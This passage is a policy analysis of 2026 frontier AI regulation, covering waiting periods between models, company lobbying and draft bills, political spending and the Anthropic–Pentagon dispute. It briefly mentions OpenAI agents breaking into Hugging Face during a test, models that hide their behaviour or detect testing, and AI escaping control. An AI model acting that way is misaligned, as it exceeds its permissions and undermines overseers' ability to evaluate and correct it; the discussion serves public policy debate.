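A wait of this kind delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the previous model lets a company do research at twice its unaided speed and the new one would raise that to 2.5 times. In 14 days of waiting, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 35. With the new model, it could do the missing 7 days' worth in 2.8 days, so the wait sets it back by only that much. By the same arithmetic, a 60-day wait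 sets it back 12 days, and a 90-day wait 18 days. The delay grows if each new model is a bigger improvement on the last. This helps to explain why Lifland estimated that the longer wait would cause a delay of only about two months.

The main benefit of waiting may be the time for testing. A new model that hides what it is doing could pass on that flaw if it helps train its successor, and a wait gives staff and evaluators a chance to catch the problem first. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly they can find deception in a model that may notice when it is being tested.

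### Whether pacing is clear, strong or possible enough

Some critics say that nobody has defined pacing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, drawing on The Next Web, points out that OpenAI's November essay did not state where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a yardstick a week earlier, but admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

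Anthropic's experience suggests that the difficulty is real. In April 2026 the company clarified its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, and in July it revised the threshold again, writing that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without that help.

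The best reply is that some parts of pacing are already precise. Outsiders can count a 14-day wait or a six-week delay, and regulators could require either one before anybody agrees on how to measure capability. Such blunt rules will sometimes delay a harmless model, but that is a modest drawback compared with waiting for a perfect definition.

People who expect alignment to take many years think pacing is too weak. Lifland wants a halt to AI research while governments negotiate. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that risk reports, tests and audits will have any effect unless someone can act on bad results. Amodei partly answers these objections, because he wants regulators to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. He could add that a halt would need the same evaluators and measurements as pacing, so building them now keeps a halt possible. But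 he also calls a pause undesirable, so a government that later wanted to use these tools to stop development might face opposition from the companies that helped design them.

After Anthropic's call in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, mainly because of Musk rather than China. "Elon Musk would never slow down", he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The two companies' pauses have since shown that he was wrong about short delays by single companies. He may still be right about a long slowdown that includes everyone, which is the kind Amodei says the danger requires. Musk's public agreement in September does little to settle this, because agreeing required no sacrifice from him. If xAI delayed a model without an incident prompting it, and let outsiders confirm the delay,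 its rivals would have a much better reason to expect that their own restraint would not simply hand Musk the lead.

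## Why company leaders ask for regulation, and which kind

A law would bind xAI whether or not Musk meant what he said in September, which gives the other companies a reason to want one. Leaders who fear a catastrophe want every developer restrained, and those who have already paid for safeguards would like their rivals to pay for them too.

Leaders may want rules for other reasons. One federal law would be easier to follow than fifty state ones, and official approval reassures customers and voters. Rules can also cost small competitors more than large ones. Or a leader may believe that rules make disaster less likely. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but each would lead to a different kind of proposal.

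| Main reason for wanting rules | What the proposal should contain |
|---|---|
| They bind rivals too | Coverage of every frontier company, and demands that the proposer already meets |
| One law replaces fifty | Broad preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state laws on the same subject |
| They confer legitimacy | Official reviews with little power to say no, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply |
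| They raise smaller firms' costs | Low thresholds, expensive licences and limits on freely downloadable models |
| They reduce a real danger | Independent testers, a power to stop training as well as sales, and room to tighten the rules later |

Some of these motives are hard to tell apart, since a leader who fears catastrophe also wants rules that bind rivals. The most informative details of a proposal are those on which a worried leader and a self-interested one would disagree, such as how small a company must be to be exempt, whether stricter state laws stay in force, and whether a company that follows the rules can still be sued.

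### Altman since 2023

On 16 May 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest model on the market, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain capability level. He also wanted independent audits, and said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects below that level.

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules. OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made the developers liable for some disasters. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily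 with the federal government.

An agency that can withdraw a developer's licence has much of the same power as one that approves each release. Between the two hearings, Trump had replaced Biden, DeepSeek had come close to the best American models, and several strong rivals to OpenAI had emerged. Any of these could have changed Altman's mind. He says in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that in 2023 he expected Congress to pass a "basic framework", and that it probably failed to because people struggle to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. That doesn't explain why he stopped asking for licensing.

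OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would do the assessing. This matches the table's prediction for a company that mainly wants one law instead of fifty. In OpenAI's defence, preemption is easier to draft, because lawyers know how to override a state law and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. But OpenAI could have proposed keeping state laws in force until the federal tests exist.

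By September Altman wanted closer scrutiny. He told Axios that working with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models became more capable. The Trump administration had just reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release, under a scheme that can give officials access for up to 30 days. Altman said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

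Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed capability thresholds close to the licence Altman wanted in 2023, except that OpenAI did not say who would judge a company's safeguards. They also openly gave competition as a reason, writing that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Altman added on X that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me".

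### Amodei since 2024

Amodei has mostly moved towards supporting stricter rules. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to cut back the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act against developers before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he first favored modest laws. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous, but he did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so legislators could later use the evidence to write better laws.

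The policy brought Anthropic into conflict with Washington in 2025, when Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic angered White House officials by lobbying against the measure, while most technology companies were courting them. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei argued that ten years was far too long because AI was advancing so quickly, and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban.

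In September 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, the California bill, now law, that requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would not wait "for consensus in Washington". Anthropic later supported similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

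Anthropic also wanted government business, so opposing the White House was risky and is fair evidence of conviction. The laws themselves placed little burden on Anthropic. Amodei pointed out at the time that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily, so the laws mainly required them to continue and other companies to do the same.

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because the Mythos model had shown how well AI could find security flaws. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He added that the most powerful systems might one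 day need rules more like those for nuclear materials, but that it was too early to write them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company framework published alongside the essay, limits its proposed rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Amodei set out five principles in November, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in detail:

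- Companies would assess the risks when they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it.
- A government agency or an authorised outsider would test models and audit companies.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successor.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capability, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if a company fell short.

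The June framework focused on blocking deployment, whereas the November principles also cover training and internal use. This addition matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that. Amodei presents the principles as an early outline rather than a finished bill. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he says "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

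### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Musk

Google has preferred to work through existing institutions. In 2023 it opposed Altman's idea of a single AI agency and wanted regulators in medicine, finance and other fields to handle AI in their own areas, with technical guidance from the government's standards institute. In 2026 it proposed an industry body. Such a body can know its field well and react quickly, but its members fund it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a blueprint for a federal law, according to ARI, an advocacy group that has its own blueprint.

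In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to get a licence and to run those models only in licensed data centres. There was a safety argument for this, because a well-run data centre can detect misuse and shut a model down. But Microsoft rents out data centres, and the requirement would have sent developers to companies like it. Of the leaders' early proposals, this one comes closest to the table's prediction for a company trying to raise smaller firms' costs.

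Zuckerberg has resisted such rules. In 2024 he and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, wrote that regulating the theoretical harms of open-source AI in advance would stifle innovation. At the time, Meta let anyone download its models, so a duty to control how people used them would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI.

Musk has asked for regulation longer than any of the others. He told American governors in 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act before harm occurred, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. But at the end of 2025 his company xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Someone can consistently want safety tests and object to disclosing data, but Musk has mostly supported regulation that had not yet become law.

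### The bill that Anthropic did not publish

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) describe what it would do. The table below compares the bill with Anthropic's public positions and with two bills from members of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was the main bill on catastrophic risk at the time of the leak. The SAFE AI Act followed in December as a discussion draft.

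| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what showing | State law | Penalties and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Qualified independent evaluators | The government, on a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Survives unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Fines tied to global revenue |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the company may pay | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department shows a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Frontier safety laws fall; child safety and some other laws survive | No change to liability reported |
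| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | A government agency or licensed outsiders | Regulators, on unacceptable risk or safeguards too weak for the model's capability | States may go further in most areas | Existing liability stays, and compliance is no defence |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Licensed independent organisations | The commerce secretary, on "imminent catastrophic risk" | Frontier safety laws fall | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying |
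| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger laws survive | Developers liable for unintended acts against third parties |

Anthropic's AI safety bill would require Commerce to prove that a danger is imminent, which is a harder condition to meet than the bill's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 deaths. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 2% chance of escaping control within a year and killing a million people. The expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, 400 times the bill's threshold, but a judge might not call a danger imminent if it had a 98% chance of not happening. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected most to the size of the harm required, because the government could not act on a model that might kill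 only a few people, but the thresholds are low for a law about catastrophes.

The evidence would often be uncertain in this way, since models may detect when someone is testing them. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate Amodei had written to in the autumn, pointed out that the bill does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

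Self-certification also weakens the testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill also doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would override state laws, Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules fell behind the technology. Amodei had compared Congress to a tree that takes a day to say hello, so it is strange that his company's bill relies on Congress for every update.

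Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, although he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks it has better provisions than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic was also cautious because it had learned to fear the government, a reason missing from the first table. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it does not specify. Under the leaked bill, Commerce would have been the only federal department able to suspend a model, and it would have needed a judge's approval. Mowshowitz, as quoted by Hashim, concluded that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than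 about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. A company can reasonably want protection from officials who act arbitrarily, but published criteria and a quick right of appeal would have provided it without making dangerous models so hard to stop.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. The bill kept the framework's main headings, but under the framework, preemption was acceptable only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework itself. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

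Six weeks later Amodei's essay took the opposite position on most of these points. He wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that the government should decide who is qualified to test. He may have wanted this all along, and the bill may have been an opening offer that his lobbyists thought could pass. The public criticism may have changed his mind. Or opposing preemption may have become politically easier, since Republicans had lost the House in the November elections and the three main bills of early December all left stronger state laws in place. A revised bill that matched the essay would be the best evidence of what Anthropic wants, because congressional staff already have the original draft and the essay does not change it.

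### Preemption and liability

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act later came. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two industry associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, quickly scrutinised its preemption of state laws. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger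 federal powers.

Companies have a fair argument for a single rule about how they train models, because a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. But if the states' rules don't contradict each other, a company can meet all fifty by following the strictest, so the state with the strictest rule can set the standard for the country. Someone worried about catastrophe may welcome that while Congress does nothing, but someone who mainly wants a lighter burden will not.

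Amodei argued in November that a company should pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it has followed every regulation. He also thinks lawsuits alone cannot ensure safety. He is right about that, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

The SAFE AI Act appears to go further than Amodei's rule. Suppose a developer's agent broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Under Amodei's rule, the victim would have to show that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft that would make the developer liable for the unintended act itself. That would give developers a stronger reason to prevent such acts, but even careful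 companies would have to pay for them.

### Where the political money went

Alex Bores wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the state's RAISE Act and had just lost a congressional primary in which the industry spent heavily.

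Most of that spending came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and generally opposes strict AI rules. It raised $125 million in its first months (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC that September (The Independent, *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*).

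The Public First network was set up to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave the network's policy arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it be spent on electing or defeating candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, and several Anthropic employees added $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The condition has limited effect, because a group that receives $40 million for its policy work can raise its election money elsewhere.

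*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. If the two counts are compatible, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more on that race and lost. Both networks then pulled back as the industry became unpopular, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

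Outside these two networks, Meta started its own super PACs for state elections in 2025 and promised them tens of millions of dollars. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms, and it names Altman among the donors. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

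Brockman's gifts are the hardest to reconcile with his company's statements. He paid for a campaign against strict rules and, on 30 November, signed OpenAI's call for shared safety standards. Leading the Future wants a national law, so the two positions conflict less than they first seem to, but it wants a light one. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had dropped a second $25 million gift by the end of September. In a message to staff quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he said that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He did not say in that passage that he had changed his mind about its aims.

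Anthropic had a similar conflict. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) describes a Public First memo in which the group's aims for 2027 include a federal law that leaves states free to make their own rules. So in October, Anthropic was funding a group that opposed a main provision of Anthropic's own draft bill.

### Three versions of the capture charge, tested

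In October 2025, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules would serve the public or the incumbent. The question is worth asking even when a company's leader is sincere, because the rules he wants may entrench his company without his intending it.

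Karpf objects to who is deciding, as the title *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* suggests. If he is right that regulation changes where money goes, then the people who draft the rules help choose which technologies and companies grow. The leading companies should not have that role, however honest they are. Nadella has a similar worry, that a few companies could end up controlling AI. Microsoft gains from a market with many models because it rents computing power to their developers, but his worry may still be justified.

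Trump has made almost the opposite charge to Sacks's, suggesting that the rules would ruin the leading companies rather than secure their dominance. The same rules cannot do both. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

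Sacks's version fits the proposals poorly. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, as Amodei pointed out in reply to him, and Anthropic's June framework has a similar threshold. Suppose that following such a law costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 4% of it, while Anthropic, at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, would pay about 0.03%. Relative to revenue, the rules would burden a mid-sized company trying to reach the frontier the most. That gives the leaders a real advantage, but it does not hurt the start-ups that Sacks says he is defending.

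Vance's question is more revealing. The leaked bill would have made audits cheap for everyone, so it was unlikely to keep competitors out. It would have served Anthropic by limiting what states, judges and most federal agencies could do to it. OpenAI's June proposal was somewhat similar, with detailed preemption provisions but only a rough outline of the tests. In both cases, capture was more likely to take the form of a weak law that protected the companies from stronger ones than of rules that drove out small firms.

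Amodei's November principles pass most of the tests for a leader who believes in the danger. They leave lawsuits and state laws in place, let regulators stop training, and apply to Anthropic's own research. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best new model, which in November was Anthropic. But a rule that slows every company also makes it harder for a rival to overtake the leader, so Karpf's and Nadella's concern remains even if Amodei is sincere. One partial remedy would be to let officials whom the companies neither choose nor pay decide when the thresholds change.

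### What is in force and what is before Congress

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

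The accord is voluntary, and Trump said after meeting industry leaders that they should police themselves because "they love our country". But his administration reviews new models and holds some back. American companies therefore already face something like the prior approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025, without a published standard or a clear right of appeal. This gives companies a stronger reason to want a law, even a strict one.

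According to Hashim and colleagues, three serious bills were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced it without Obernolte, though the two were still talking.
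- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It is the nearest of the three to what Altman proposed in 2023, and it would turn the administration's informal practice into law.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is the strictest and the only one with a sponsor from each party. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improved, which in effect would allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

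Obernolte had hoped in September that Congress could combine his bills and vote on them in December. The administration remains wary of anything that slows the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not.

Even if Congress voted quickly, much of the SAFE AI Act might take effect too late for the danger Amodei describes. The act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, well after the 6-to-12-month window Amodei gave in September 2026 for a possible takeover of the internet.

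## Who sets the limits when the government is the customer

In 2026 an AI company tried to bar the government from using its model in two ways, as a condition of sale. The Pentagon replied that it would accept no limits except the law. They disagreed over whether a private company may sell to an elected government and still refuse it a lawful use, especially once soldiers depend on the product. Hardly anyone denies that a company may decline to sell to an army at all.

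### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could do things with Claude that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

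In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract. That month, in a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials still cited the executive's remark as a reason for distrust.

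Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to supply what it needs for national security. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

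Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

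Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" who may subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product's function |
| Whether motive matters | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
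| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one designation were unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The two rulings are compatible. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. They also accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions", but considered this irrelevant under the law they were applying.

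The courts disagree about why the government acted, and each has some evidence for its view. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance in his announcement. These statements are good evidence that the widest sanctions were a punishment. But Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to a contract term, and would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had said nothing in public. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

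They also stressed different facts about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that once a model is running on military systems, the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, alter it or shut it down. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had stopped government users from doing some tasks, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic could still, in principle, train a new model to refuse. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so the remaining danger, which exists with any company's model, is a refusal that the tests miss.

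The D.C. Circuit's reading therefore applies well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests the government could now designate an online software provider simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

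Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but other federal agencies may use it.

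### Amodei's case for refusing

Amodei gave his reasons to CBS News just after Trump's order, in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He first argued that the law lags behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' locations, personal details and political affiliations from private firms. Few people worried about this when nobody could analyse so much data, but AI now can. "Lawful" therefore includes activities that were impractical when the laws were written, so legislators never considered them.

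Amodei also argued that some uses of AI endanger democracy. An army of human soldiers depends on many people's consent and common sense, and some may refuse an unlawful order. He asked the interviewer to imagine ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group. Someone has to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". If AI helps a government escape the checks on it, an election may no longer be enough to correct the mistake.

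This argument supports a permanent limit, but Amodei opposes fully autonomous weapons only for now. He said that Anthropic was "not categorically against" them and that democracies might need them if their enemies had them. He objected that today's models are too unpredictable and might kill civilians or friendly troops. Anthropic offered to help develop prototypes in a controlled setting, but he said the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use from the start. The reliability argument doesn't depend on AI companies having special rights, because a manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product works.

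His next premise was that a private seller may choose its terms, and that the government can use another contractor if it dislikes them. He would have accepted that outcome, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But in the same interview he reported that officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or more. The better Anthropic's product is, the harder it is for a customer to switch, and the more Anthropic's terms resemble a veto. Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto had some basis, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted control over operations beyond its usage policy.

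Amodei said that Congress should settle the matter. He admitted that it was "not tenable" in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to argue over it, and presented the red lines as a stopgap. The interviewer objected that Congress would never catch up if AI kept advancing so fast. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because only two issues were in dispute. That is too optimistic, since AI has already raised two such issues and will probably raise more. His stopgap could last for years, during which unelected executives would decide when the law was out of date.

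He also said that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99% of the military's uses and that, as far as it knew, nobody in the field had run into the two exceptions. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reports the same claim. If he was right, neither side was giving up much in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who would decide about future uses.

### Altman's case for deferring to elected institutions

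OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. Altman said he shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he opposed the designation of his rival. But he thought that elected institutions should decide how a country defends itself, and that AI companies should work with those institutions rather than act as if they had more authority than the government.

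The principle behind this is accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, and courts and Congress can stop one, but the public has no such power over Altman or Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a military risk even if the supplier means no harm. Commanders cannot plan operations that depend on software if it might not carry out their orders.

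Altman's argument is strongest when legislators have considered a use and decided to allow it. It is weaker when a use is lawful only because nobody has legislated about it. In that case, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to an executive branch official rather than Congress, and the official may make it in secret.

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement, though not the whole contract, and amended it within days after widespread criticism.

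| | Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI's agreement, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, with stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until they are reliable and properly overseen | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
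| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus OpenAI's own safeguards on models it runs in the cloud and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar positions on surveillance. OpenAI's March amendment covers purchased data, the gap Amodei had described to CBS. But the amendment's use of the word "intentional" still leaves out a risk Anthropic had raised with the Pentagon, that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

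The weapons clauses differ much more. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause therefore mostly holds the Pentagon to its own rules. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. The clause still permits any autonomous weapon that the policy already allowed.

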